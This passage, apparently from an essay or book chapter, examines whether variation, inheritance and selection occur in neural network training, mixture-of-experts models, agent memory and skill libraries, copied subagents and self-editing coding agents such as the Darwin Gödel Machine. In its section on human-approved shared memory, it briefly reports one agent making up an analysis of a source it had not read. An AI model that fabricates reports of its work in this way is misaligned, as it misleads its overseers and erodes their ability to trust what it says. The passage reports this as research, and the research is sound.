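Some training methods deliberately remove parts of a network. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied continual learning, in which training keeps changing the weights as new data arrive. They found that networks trained for a long time on new tasks gradually lose the ability to learn, and they designed a method that removes parts of the network to deal with this problem.

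In one experiment, networks had to learn thousands of tasks in sequence. In each task, they learned to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder. On early tasks, networks reached up to 88% accuracy on new images. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse. In related experiments, many units became inactive or came to resemble one another.

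Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a few steps to ordinary gradient descent:

1. The program tracks each unit's utility, a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. From time to time, it finds the unit with the lowest utility among those above a minimum age.
3. It gives this unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb the rest of the network.
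4. It protects the new unit from replacement until it reaches the minimum age.

Replacement is slow. In a second image experiment, in which the network had to learn 100 kinds of image, five more at a time, the program replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. That still came to more than 5,000 replacements in that layer over the whole run. By the end, the standard system was 5% less accurate than a network retrained from scratch, whereas continual backpropagation showed no loss of plasticity.

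Dohare and colleagues describe the method as "a form of variation and selection in the space of neuron-like units". Units vary and useful ones last longer, but the units that replace discarded ones inherit nothing from the successful ones. It is like a gardener who always replaces the weakest plants with shop-bought seed instead of seed from the best plants.

The method fits Arthur's conditions better than plain gradient descent does. The new incoming weights are random, and utility determines which units stay. This is much like spinning the wrong wheels of the lock while leaving the right ones alone. But gradient descent still accounts for most of the learning, because a new unit has no effect until training gives it a nonzero outgoing weight.

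The evaluator is also crude because it measures the size of a unit's contribution, not whether the contribution helps, so a unit that contributes heavily to errors could remain in the network. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) describes an alternative that measures how much removing a weight changes the loss, but this takes more computation.

Several later methods keep the idea of utility but change what happens to unsuccessful units. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) partly resets every neuron by mixing its current weights with random ones. Neurons of average or low utility get a larger share of random weights than those of high utility. Persistence therefore becomes a matter of degree, although neurons still don't copy one another. *Load Balancing Neurons* instead controls how often neurons fire, which could keep units in use without replacing them.

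Replacing units doesn't always help. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tested continual backpropagation on simulated robot-control tasks and found that it generally did no better than the learning method it was added to. The paper's explanation is that networks in these tasks needed stability more than extra plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that loss of plasticity is less serious when tasks change gradually instead of abruptly.

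### Copied experts

Engineers do sometimes copy part of a network. Many language models contain blocks of units that process every token, or piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of these blocks with several alternative blocks, called experts. A small network called a router sends each token to only a few experts, so the model can have many more weights without using them all for every token.

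In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) made such models from ordinary trained ones. They replaced half of the blocks with groups of experts, typically 32 to a group, and each expert began as an exact copy of the block it replaced. Only the router started with random weights. They then continued training, and the experts became different from one another as they processed different tokens.

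The copies saved a lot of training. Improving one image model's score by at least 1% took 58% more training time with ordinary training and 13% more with upcycling. A language model with experts trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one only after using about 120% of the original model's training budget. Frank distinguishes learning that a unit passes on from learning that disappears with it. This is clearly the first kind, because each expert starts with everything the original block had learned.

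One block becomes 32 experts, each a copy that inherits its weights. But every replaced block gets the same number of copies, whether it works well or badly, so the blocks don't differ in fitness at this stage. The experts then make no further copies, so they aren't units of evolution by Maynard Smith's definition.

In practice, exact copying also makes it hard for experts to specialise, because identical experts initially receive the same training signals, as *Marco-MoE* (2026) explains. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) got better results by replacing part of each copy with random weights, using a re-initialisation ratio of one half. Too much random change can damage what the original block had learned, as *SPRI* (2026) points out. Biological inheritance involves a similar trade-off between fidelity and variation. *OLMoE* (2024), which trained its model from scratch, suggests that the weights of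 a well-trained block may also leave little room for further exploration.

### Can the router select among experts?

After copying, the router can send more tokens to some experts than to others. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, which may make it more useful, so that it receives even more. In *ECo-MoE* (2026), a system for evolving robots, routing gradually concentrated on a single expert unless the designers added a penalty to keep it varied.

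A router's probabilities always add up to 1, so one can write their changes as a replicator equation. This doesn't make the experts replicators, because an expert that the router favors gains influence but isn't copied. The other experts also stay in the network unless something removes them.

*Guided by the Experts* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that a suitable pruning procedure removes all unused experts and keeps those that have learned a useful feature. But pruning after training is only one-off sorting, because it creates no new experts.

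Designers often prevent even this much selection. According to *Dirichlet-Prior Shaping* (2025), they commonly add a load-balancing penalty, which encourages the router to use all experts equally. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) tested such a penalty on a model with 16 experts and found that it leaves "nothing to prune". The penalty could also make training less likely to succeed, even when equal use was the correct solution.

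Of the methods considered here, MASS comes closest to meeting Lewontin's conditions. Park and Park (2025) use it in *How Many Experts Are Enough?* to find the right number of experts during training. MASS detects when an expert's gradients have become unusually large and point in a direction unrelated to its current weights, and treats this as a sign that the expert has too many different jobs. It then copies the expert, along with the router weights that send tokens to it. The copy receives the full training update, while the original receives only the part aligned with its existing weights. A penalty then pushes the two towards different tokens.

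When the program adds another expert, it temporarily switches off the previous one it added and removes it for good if the loss doesn't get worse. Some experts therefore leave copies and others don't, and the copies inherit learned weights and vary as training continues. A copy could later be copied itself.

Still, very little evolution can happen this way. MASS makes copies only during the first 10% of training, and in tests on artificial data it ended with an average of 12.4 experts, so a typical run kept at most about 11 copies. It also selects experts for copying because they are overloaded rather than successful, and the penalty then makes each copy less like its parent. *EMO* (2026) also expands its pool of experts in several stages, which could produce copies of copies if each stage builds new experts from existing ones.

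### Frozen networks and continual learning

Developers have usually frozen a network's weights after training, which Dohare and colleagues described in 2024 as standard practice for language models before release. The weights of a frozen network still differ, and the router may use some experts more than others, but using a weight doesn't change it. No variants appear or disappear, so selection among the weights can't happen, however long people use the model.

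Continual learning removes this limit. If a network made one update per second and replaced units at the rate in the second image experiment, it would replace about 430 units a day in a layer of 512. New variation and unequal persistence would continue for as long as training ran. The evaluator might change too, because a unit useful for this month's data may be useless for next month's.

But further training doesn't guarantee that useful variation will continue. Dohare and colleagues found that ordinary networks lose diversity as they learn, and they concluded that long-term learning needs a source of random change. Their own results complicate this conclusion slightly, because a penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, also preserved the ability to learn through a sequence of at least 5,000 two-way image classification tasks.

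Continual learning doesn't supply inheritance between units either. A designer could add it by changing the third step of continual backpropagation so that the new unit starts as an altered copy of a successful one. If the copied features helped the new unit last or be copied in turn, the units would meet all three of Lewontin's conditions as long as training continued.

### The verdict under each view

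| Case | Selection needs copying | Persistence is enough | The conditions hold by degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | No, because nothing multiplies | Doubtful, because the gradient directs the changes | Far from a paradigm case |
| Competing circles | No | Yes for sorting, doubtful for cumulative selection | Marginal, with real competition but no offspring |
| Continual backpropagation | No, because new units inherit nothing | Yes | Marginal, with plenty of variation but no heritability |
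| Experts copied once | No, because the copies don't copy themselves again | Only if some experts are later removed or changed less than others | Marginal, with high fidelity but no differences in reproduction |
| Experts copied during training, as in MASS | Yes, but only briefly | Yes | The closest case, with very few generations |
| Frozen network | No | No | No |

On the view that the conditions hold by degrees, what does the selecting also matters. Gradient descent involves more foresight than dog breeding, because the program calculates the effect of every small change before making it, though only for one step. The utility measure in continual backpropagation involves no foresight, because it only records how much each unit has contributed recently. People choose both procedures in advance and can also switch selection off, as they do when they balance the use of experts or freeze the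 weights.

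## Do stored routines and memories qualify?

Freezing a network's weights stops selection among them, but an AI system with frozen weights can still change its own files. AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line, often save procedures that worked and look them up for similar tasks. Some saved entries last much longer than others, and some become the basis for new ones.

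### From a finished task to a saved routine

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimSkill*, describe an agent that sets itself practice tasks in SUMO, a program for simulating road traffic. For each task:

1. The agent compares the task with short descriptions of everything in its library and retrieves at most ten entries.
2. It writes and runs scripts, using those entries as a guide.
3. Another model instance, the critic, checks the result. If the critic rejects it, the agent tries again, up to three times in all.
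4. The agent looks for a reusable lesson, which can come from a failure as well as a success. If the library already has a similar entry, the agent revises it. Otherwise it writes a new one.
5. After every ten changes or so, the agent compares the changed entries with the rest of the library, merges duplicates, repairs broken references and removes entries that newer ones have replaced.

In about 80 hours of running over five days, the library grew from 5 routines and 10 pages of facts to 150 routines and 153 pages. The system raised the success rate on new tasks by up to 25 percentage points, but the library didn't help every language model that Liu and colleagues tried.

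Writing and revising stored entries supplies variation. Deletion rules can supply differences in fitness, and so can retrieval rules, but only if retrieval affects which entries the system keeps or copies. Inheritance is harder to find because it requires the agent to use an old entry as the template for a new one, which many systems don't do. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent memory, calls skill acquisition "an evolutionary process", but its account of skill acquisition includes routines that people write by hand as well as those that agents discover or combine.

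Whether stored routines and memories qualify depends on what the system does with its old entries. It can store them and delete some, rewrite them in place, or write new entries from them.

### A cache that deletes its least-used entry

A cache is a store of limited size that deletes something when it needs room. Suppose one holds four notes and deletes whichever the agent has retrieved least often. This is its record over the last 100 retrievals:

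| Note | Times retrieved | Extra tasks solved because of it |
|---|---|---|
| General advice to check the answer | 60 | 0 |
| The owner's preferred date format | 25 | 1 |
| How to log in to the payroll system | 12 | 6 |
| How to restore a damaged database | 3 | 3 |

The cache deletes the database note, which helped every time the agent used it, and keeps the general advice, which never helped. The average number of retrievals among the original notes rises from 25 to 32.3, while the average number of extra tasks solved falls from 2.5 to 2.3. If the cache deletes the payroll note next, the averages become 42.5 retrievals and 0.5 extra tasks solved. In the Price equation for the first deletion, the covariance of fitness with retrievals is 7.33, and the covariance of fitness with extra tasks solved is −0.17.

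The rule therefore selects for notes that are retrieved often. An agent usually retrieves a note because its description resembles the task, so selection favours broad descriptions. One could test this by rewriting the database note's description to say that it applies to any problem with data, while leaving the advice unchanged. If the agent then retrieved the note more often, the note would last longer even though its advice was no better.

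A new note has no retrievals, so the rule would delete it immediately unless the system protected it for a while. With that protection, the cache works much like continual backpropagation, the training method that replaces a network's least useful units with random ones. In both, useful or popular items stay and new ones replace others, but the new ones inherit nothing.

A single unchanging note can't meet Arthur's conditions, but the cache comes closer. Each slot is like a wheel on his combination lock. The slot keeps its note while that note is retrieved often, and changes otherwise. The cache can therefore accumulate frequently retrieved notes, but they will be useful only to the extent that retrieval correlates with usefulness.

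### How often do popularity and usefulness differ?

The mismatch need not be large in practice. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared rules for deleting memories in three agents. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. Each agent saves records that pair a task with the output it produced, and retrieves records of similar tasks as examples.

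One rule periodically deleted records that the agent had retrieved no more than once in the last 200 or 300 tasks. Another deleted records retrieved at least five times if the resulting work was poor on average. The table shows success rates, with final record counts in brackets, when the system saved only outputs that matched the correct answer closely enough.

| Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
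|---|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Delete rarely retrieved records | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Delete records that gave poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |

Deleting rarely retrieved records made the memory much smaller and barely changed performance. Most of those records were apparently redundant, unlike the database note. But selecting records for usefulness worked better than selecting them for frequent retrieval in all three cases.

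This advantage depended on a reliable evaluator. When a language model rated the outputs instead, deleting records with poor ratings lowered the success rate on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. Xiong and colleagues explain that such a model can rate good work as bad, which removes useful examples. The deletion rule then selects for records that the model rates highly, whether or not they are useful.

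### Records that leave descendants

An agent's memories can reproduce, even though they resemble caches in that nothing rewrites a record after the agent saves it. The agent sees old records while producing output that it may save next. If it saves output that resembles the retrieved records, the new record is their descendant.

The driving agent retrieves one record per task, so each new record has a single parent, apart from whatever the language model adds. The health-record agent retrieves four records and the network agent three, which makes parentage harder to trace. For all three, the more often the agent retrieves a record, the more chances that record has to leave descendants.

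Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output tended to resemble the retrieved output too. They call this the "experience-following property". For the health-record agent, they measured the similarity between outputs with a program that detects copied code.

This doesn't yet measure heritability. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so two outputs could match even if the agent ignored its memory. The graphs show running averages over a sequence of tasks rather than the relation between each parent and its offspring. According to the appendix, the driving agent's score compares the agent's path with the correct path, which would measure accuracy rather than resemblance to a stored record.

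Changing what the records contain gives better evidence. Xiong and colleagues had the driving agent retrieve the same records as before, but with the correct path in place of each stored output. Performance with the corrected records differed immediately from performance with the originals, so the agent's output depended on the contents of the records and not just on the task. When the agent saved everything, or saved whatever a language model approved, the gap grew as it worked through more tasks, because flawed outputs became examples for later ones and the flaws spread.

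The rules for adding records show how much this can matter. All the agents began with 100 or 180 records.

| Rule for adding records | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what matches the correct answer closely enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

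The agent did worse when it saved everything than when it saved nothing, even though the memory grew to more than 1,000 records in every case. Selection continued, because the agent still retrieved some records more than others, but it now favored whichever records were likely to be retrieved, and errors were inherited too. The strict rule simulates a person checking each output against the right answer, which would be impractical for most owners across thousands of tasks.

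The agent retrieved some records for similar tasks but produced outputs that didn't resemble those in the records. The rule that deleted records with poor results removed many of these records. So besides keeping good records, the rule tended to keep those that passed on their contents, which should make later selection more effective.

### Routines rewritten in place

A library can also improve when the agent revises an entry and discards the old version. SimSkill had a routine for downloading street maps, but its script failed for places with negative longitudes, such as those in the Americas. The agent found the fault while building a routine for GPS data and fixed it. Versions that work tend to last longer in such a library because the agent has less reason to change them.

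This fits Arthur's second condition, that some states last longer than others, but a faulty routine could stay unchanged indefinitely if the agent never uses it. SimSkill removes entries only when others duplicate or replace them, and Liu and colleagues leave forgetting based on frequency of use to future work. Frequent use may even shorten a version's life by exposing its faults.

The edits also fail Arthur's requirement that changes be random. The language model diagnoses a fault before proposing a change, although its diagnoses often need testing. In one task about shared bicycles, the critic rejected three of the agent's conclusions in a row. The agent then saved a page of facts about what the simulator can do, but no new routine. This process involves more trial and error than gradient descent, though it uses more foresight than trying lock combinations at random.

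Improvements also had little time to build up. SimSkill made 60 revisions to its routines. If each revision changed one routine, at least 90 of the final 150 had never been revised. The pages of facts had 201 revisions in total, about 1.3 per page.

On the copying view, rewriting in place isn't enough for natural selection, because each version has exactly one successor and then disappears. *Skill-R1* (Vishe, Surana and colleagues, 2026) shows how far improvement can go this way. In its system, a frozen language model attempts a task several times using a routine, and a program scores the attempts. A second, smaller model then writes the next routine from the record of all the earlier routines and their scores.

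On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require tools and several steps of reasoning, the frozen model solved 6.1% without routines. It solved 30.9% with routines from an untrained writer and 41.8% after training had improved the writer. On 100 web-navigation tasks, the figures were 2%, 19% and 26%. Some of the gain may come from the starting routines, which a stronger model wrote.

The routines improve because the writer gets better at writing them, not because they compete with each other. Every routine gets one successor, whatever its score, so the covariance term in the Price equation is 0. The writer's training favours revisions that improve on their predecessors, but it works by adjusting the writer's weights with gradients.

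### When the whole library is the unit

*MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of instructions about what an agent should remember. The library starts with four entries, for inserting, updating, deleting or skipping a memory. Every 100 training steps, a language model reviews recent failures and makes up to three changes, editing entries or adding new ones. The system keeps snapshots of the library and returns to the best earlier one if performance gets worse.

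The new entries mattered more than the edits for one of the two language models tested. The figures are a judging model's scores for answers to questions about long conversations.

| Version of MemSkill | Llama model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Four original entries, never changed | 46.5 | 36.2 |
| Original entries edited, none added | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Entries edited and added | 53.8 | 54.1 |

Zhang and colleagues trained the system only with the Llama model, but the resulting library also worked with the Qwen model. So an entry's success doesn't depend entirely on the model that reads it.

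Restoring a snapshot selects among whole libraries, because a good new entry is lost if it was added in the same round as a harmful one. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) extend this approach in *SkillVine*. They note that most systems update only the latest version of a library, but theirs can return to an earlier version and branch off from it. Their system had the best test performance in nine of ten combinations of benchmark and model.

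When a library of routines branches into two versions, it has reproduced. Both versions inherit most of their entries from the same parent, and the system can develop whichever does better. So versions of a whole library can meet Lewontin's conditions even when no single routine inside them leaves more than one successor.

### Routines as templates for new ones

In some systems, the parent is an individual routine. In *SkillForge*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a language model an existing skill, its success rate and examples of recent failures, and ask for an improved version. The parent stays in the library. The improved version, the child, starts on trial. Its generation number is its parent's plus one, so its own children would form a third generation.

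In this system, a skill's "fitness" is its success rate. A higher success rate helps a skill survive but, among middling skills, makes it less likely to reproduce. A skill becomes eligible for deletion if its success rate is below 40% once the agent has used it often enough. When the system picks parents from among middling skills, it favours those with lower success rates because they have more room to improve. A skill that succeeds 50% of the time is 25% more likely to be picked than one that succeeds 60% of the time.

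In a test with simulated household tasks, the library grew from 44 skills to 100, even though the system deleted 32. At least 56 of the final skills must therefore have descended from others. This is reproduction in Maynard Smith's sense, provided that the new skills resemble their parents.

Reproduction contributed rather little to the results, however. The table shows success rates for the full system and for versions with one step missing.

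| Version of SkillForge | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.4% | 78.4% |
| No rewriting of skills into children | 91.8% | 76.8% |
| No deletion during training | 91.4% | 75.9% |
| No round of deletion before training | 90.7% | 74.9% |

Skipping the first round of deletion did more harm than leaving out all the children. That round is one-off sorting, although it also cleaned up the examples that Ge and colleagues first trained the model on. They trained each version only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, a library can meet all of Lewontin's conditions and get most of its benefit from a simpler process.

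The usefulness of particular skills also changed during training. Of the 318 deleted skills in the data, 57% had once been successful enough for the system to class them as stable. As the model improved, instructions that had helped it began to hinder it, so the environment in which the skills competed changed even though the evaluator stayed the same.

The deletion rule can matter more than anything else. Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Pro*, also write new skills from old ones, and they keep a pool of fixed size. They admit a new skill only if a test predicts that it will do better than its parent, and they delete the skills with the lowest scores. A diagram of two lineages shows parents giving rise to several children, some of which the system soon deletes. In Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the average scores over 50 games were:

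| Version of Skill-Pro | Average score |
|---|---|
| No skills | 0.388 |
| Starting skills, never changed | 0.482 |
| New skills from old, deleting the oldest | 0.439 |
| New skills from old, deleting the lowest-scoring | 0.606 |

If the system always deletes the oldest skill, good skills disappear as quickly as bad ones, and the pool did worse on average than one that never changed. Individual games varied a lot, but the order of these averages makes sense because variation and inheritance are useful only if differences in fitness follow differences in quality.

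*EvoSkill-S1* (2026) similarly has a trained model write child skills and an evaluator decide which enter the library. SimSkill is a less clear case. It built its GPS routine from existing procedures for importing road networks, reconstructing traffic demand and analysing results. If the new routine only calls an old one, the old one is used more but has no offspring. If the agent writes the old steps into the new routine, those steps have been copied, although the new routine as a whole has several parents and may not resemble any of them.

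The three views give different verdicts on these designs:

| Design | Selection needs copying | Persistence is enough | The conditions hold by degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache whose new entries owe nothing to old ones | No | Yes for sorting; cumulative selection only for the cache as a whole | Marginal, with no heritability |
| Records that serve as examples for new records | Yes, if outputs follow the examples | Yes | Closer, but fidelity depends on how alike the tasks are |
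| Routines rewritten in place | No, unless the system branches from old versions | Probably, though the edits are not random | Marginal, with inheritance but one successor each |
| Routines used as templates for new ones | Yes, if children resemble parents | Yes | The closest, with fidelity still unknown |

### When a person decides what to keep

In all these systems, a program applies the rule for keeping or deleting entries. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that whoever decides what goes into a memory shared by several agents is performing selection. A system may keep every entry, keep only those that pass an automatic test, let an automated process apply principles that people wrote, or ask a person to approve each entry.

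Human approval is slow and can reflect the person's biases, and it fails when the person doesn't understand the subject. But a person can select for qualities that are hard to score, such as honesty about evidence, which makes the person a breeder in the full sense.

Their evidence comes from one working system. Before the system had rules for shared memory, its agents automatically added entries to a file, and three false but plausible ones stayed there until an audit. Later, a reviewer rejected a new version of the system's register because it had defects, then accepted a revised version. When another agent joined, it gained access to the shared memory but kept its private notes separate. Approval didn't prevent mistakes. One agent made up an analysis of a source it hadn't read, and the operator responded by approving a rule that agents should abstain in such cases.

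These cases show that selection by human approval can work in practice and leave a record that others can inspect. Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge that the cases can't establish how often human approval catches errors or whether it works better than an automatic rule. Nobody counted all the entries in the file where the three false ones were found, so there is no error rate. The system was also small and new. In April 2026 it had 12 records of events, 8 approved principles, and 22 recorded versions of 17 files and other resources. If every resource had at least one recorded version, only five of the 22 were later versions, so little evolution could have occurred.

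Cuadros and colleagues call a memory heritable if it lasts long enough for an agent to reload it, shapes behaviour, and can affect later agents or versions of the system. A rule that nobody ever copies or rewrites could pass this test. Such a rule persists and has influence, but it isn't heritable in Lewontin's sense because it has no offspring to resemble it.

Their advice to keep rejected entries on record would still help with measurement. Calculating how strongly selection favours a trait requires knowing which entries failed as well as which survived, so it can't be done if a library deletes its failures without recording them.

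### Measuring heritability between routines

None of these papers estimates heritability across generations of routines, and published estimates seem to be rare or absent, although the calculation is simple. Suppose one routine has 4 steps and another has 12, and a language model rewrites each of them ten times. If the new versions average 7 and 9 steps, the parents differ by 8 steps and their offspring by 2, so heritability is 2/8, or 0.25. At the same rate, the next generation would differ by half a step. Selection would have to act quickly, because two rewrites would remove almost all of the difference in average length between the two families.

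Ge and colleagues have released snapshots of their skill libraries with each skill's success rate. If the snapshots also identify each child's parent, one could compare the success rates of parents and children, though a simple comparison would be misleading. The system chooses parents partly because they have done badly, and some of them will just have been unlucky, so even exact copies would tend to do better than their parents had. The underlying model also improves during training, which helps the children regardless of what they inherited.

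Routines may also resemble each other without inheritance. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) found that libraries for web search and mathematics came to contain mostly the same few families of skill, such as checks against answering too early. It attributes this to the language model rediscovering common types of failure from the data instead of copying them from a list. A model with strong biases could similarly produce much the same child routine from any parent routine.

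Biologists separate the effects of inheritance and upbringing by moving eggs between nests. An equivalent test for stored routines would have a language model write new routines from the same task and the same failure reports, but with a different parent routine each time. If the new routines differed in the same ways as their parents, the differences would be inherited. Without this test, a strong resemblance between parent and child might only mean that the same model wrote both.

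## Does copying subagents qualify?

A language model rewrites a stored routine imperfectly, but a program can copy a subagent exactly, thousands of times. Selection cannot act on identical subagents unless they come to differ in ways they can pass on.

### What a discarded subagent leaves behind

Subagents with the same frozen model and the same instruction still behave differently. They get different pieces of the task, and a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so even two subagents with the same piece may take different steps. The differences build up in each subagent's context, which is the text the model works from, including the instruction, any files it has read and its own earlier steps. If the control program deletes the context once it has the result, the next subagent starts from the same point as the first.

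Suppose 50 such subagents each attempt 100 tasks and have an even chance of solving each one. The best 19 will average about 5 points above the whole group through luck alone. The program could start the next group as "copies" of those 19, but the new subagents would still have an even chance of solving each task.

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, shows how the response to selection (R) depends on heritability (h²). Suppose a group of subagents solves 60% of its tasks on average, and the subagents that the evaluator picks as parents solve 65%. The selection differential (S) is then 5 percentage points. The middle value of h² below is only an example.

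| What the next group inherits | Heritability (h²) | Response (R) | Next group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the program deletes the contexts | 0 | 0 points | 60% |
| Notes that pass on part of the parents' advantage | 0.4 | 2 points | 62% |
| Everything that made the parents better | 1 | 5 points | 65% |

The discarded subagents don't qualify on the copying view because, like sterile worker ants, they have no offspring. They don't qualify on the persistence view either, since none of them lasts beyond its task.

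### Adding inheritance step by step

The simplest way to add inheritance is to let each subagent leave notes for a successor. If a subagent finds a quicker way to search a database, its successor can use the same method. Selection also requires the program to start more successors from some notes than from others.

A successor may ignore notes, but it normally follows its instruction from the start. Letting a subagent write its successor's instruction therefore introduces variation that affects behaviour and that the successor can pass on. However, rewriting the instruction risks losing something important.

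*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) tested this with a small language model that answered 180 reasoning questions by following three lines of instructions. The model then saw one question it had got wrong and its correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. Of 27 usable new versions, 14 led to the right answer on that question. But the average score on all 180 questions fell by 19 points, and only four versions beat the original.

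Much of the damage involved changes to a line telling the model to keep its reasoning short and end with its answer in a set form. The 9 versions that kept this line word for word lost 4.9 points on average, while the 18 that changed it lost 26. More lenient scoring removed about half of the overall loss, because the model had often put its answer in the wrong form or run out of space. Rewriting could also help when the instructions contained errors. After Rong He planted wrong rules in them, new versions gained 5.4 points on average.

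In the Price equation, a loss of this kind belongs to the transmission term, and a loss of 19 points would outweigh a selection differential of 5 even if heritability were 1. In a second experiment, a program added the line about reasoning length and answer form automatically, so the model couldn't edit it. Rewriting sound instructions then lowered scores on new questions by at most about 1 point. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a designer can improve inheritance by preventing the model from editing essential text.

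Copying the full context preserves much more. A program can pause a subagent halfway through a proof and start ten instances from the same text. All ten start with everything the original had worked out, then diverge by chance. If the program stops the unpromising ones and copies the promising ones again, the population meets all three of Lewontin's conditions without any change to the model's weights.

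Even then, the heritability of a subagent's score can be well below 1. A useful intermediate result passes to every copy, but a subagent that did well because it got easy tasks has no advantage to pass on. Also, when a context reaches its maximum length, the system has to cut or summarise it, and a summary is less faithful than a copy.

Finally, a developer can retrain the model on the best runs, so that what it learned remains after every context is gone. But if all later subagents use the same retrained model, they have no inherited differences, and the next round of selection can act only on chance differences. To keep heritable variation in the weights, the developer would have to train several models on different runs and start more subagents from the better models.

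| Feature added | What it supplies | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notes for a successor | Some inheritance | Differences in the number of successors |
| Instructions written by the previous subagent | Heritable variation | Fidelity, and differences in the number of successors |
| Copies of the full context | Nearly exact inheritance of the text | A rule that copies some contexts more than others |
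| One model retrained on the best runs | Inheritance through the weights | Inherited differences within the next group |

### Coding agents that edit themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine combines inheritance, variation and selection in a working system. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. Only the code evolves. In each round:

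1. The control program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A language model reads the record of one of the parent's failures and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

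The program favours parents with high scores and few children. Rong He gives the rule for an agent with score s and c children:

weight = 1 / [(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × (1 + c)]

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After four children, its weight falls to 0.1, slightly below the 0.12 of a childless agent that solves only 30%. A good score therefore helps an agent reproduce, but the rule keeps one successful agent from taking over.

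If the archive and its control program count as one AI system, the coding agents are parts of it, and they meet Lewontin's conditions. Their code varies, better agents tend to have more offspring, and each child starts with its parent's code. Heritability has also been measured for these agents, unlike for stored routines. In the main run, Rong He found a slope of 0.65 from parents' scores to their children's. At that value, a selection differential of 5 points would give a response of 3.25 points.

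After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to existing Python software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the program used during the search, so part of its lead on those tasks was probably luck or a fit to those particular tasks.

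The evolved code also worked with models other than the one it evolved with. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%.

### Removing the archive or the self-modification

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without its archive, so each new agent that still worked replaced its parent. In another version, they removed self-modification by having the first agent make every edit to its descendants. The full system did best on both benchmarks. Rong He later analysed the public logs and simulated the three SWE-bench runs, assuming that edits neither helped nor harmed on average.

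| Version | Best score on SWE-bench | Average change per edit | Best score in the middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | +1.1 points | 37–65% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39% | −0.7 points | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | +0.1 points | 23–27% |

Without the archive, the code still varied and children still inherited it, but a higher score didn't lead to more offspring. The best score hardly rose above the starting 20%. Lack of selection may not be the only reason, because edits in that run also changed scores less than edits in the full system did.

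The evidence on self-modification is weaker. The simulated ranges for the full system and the version with a fixed editor overlap a lot, and the logs contain only one SWE-bench run of each, so chance could explain much of the 11-point gap. Rong He also found no sign that better agents made better edits. On SWE-bench, though, 49% of self-editing agents' attempts produced a working child, compared with 33% when the first agent did all the editing. The first agent's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of its run to 23% in the second, as the code it had to edit became less like its own.

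Language models can diagnose faults before proposing changes, so Rong He tested whether their edits were more likely to repair the failures that prompted them. The test relied on the program usually picking at random which failure to show the model. Across six runs, 12 of 145 edits repaired the failure that prompted them, whereas 16.4 would be expected if the choice of failure made no difference. A typical edit in the main run fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. The idea for the test came from Luria and Delbrück's 1943 work, which showed that bacterial mutations arise independently of the conditions that later favour them.

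The diagnoses may still have been useful, because an edit that helped with every failure equally would also fail this test, and the system was explicitly set up to seek general improvements. But the simulations show that selection among edits with no average benefit could have produced gains as large as those observed, so the foresight that Boudry and Friederich emphasise in human engineering may have contributed little here.

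### Selecting families and borrowing from relatives

Later systems choose parents differently and use different information to make edits. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can still become a parent if its descendants do well.

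*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) kept this way of choosing parents and added two kinds of edit. In one, an agent compares its own attempts at different tasks and looks for a recurring weakness. In the other, called cross-lineage hybridization, it studies how an agent from another line handled the same task. It tries to work out what the other agent did well and adapt that to its own code, rather than pasting in the other agent's code.

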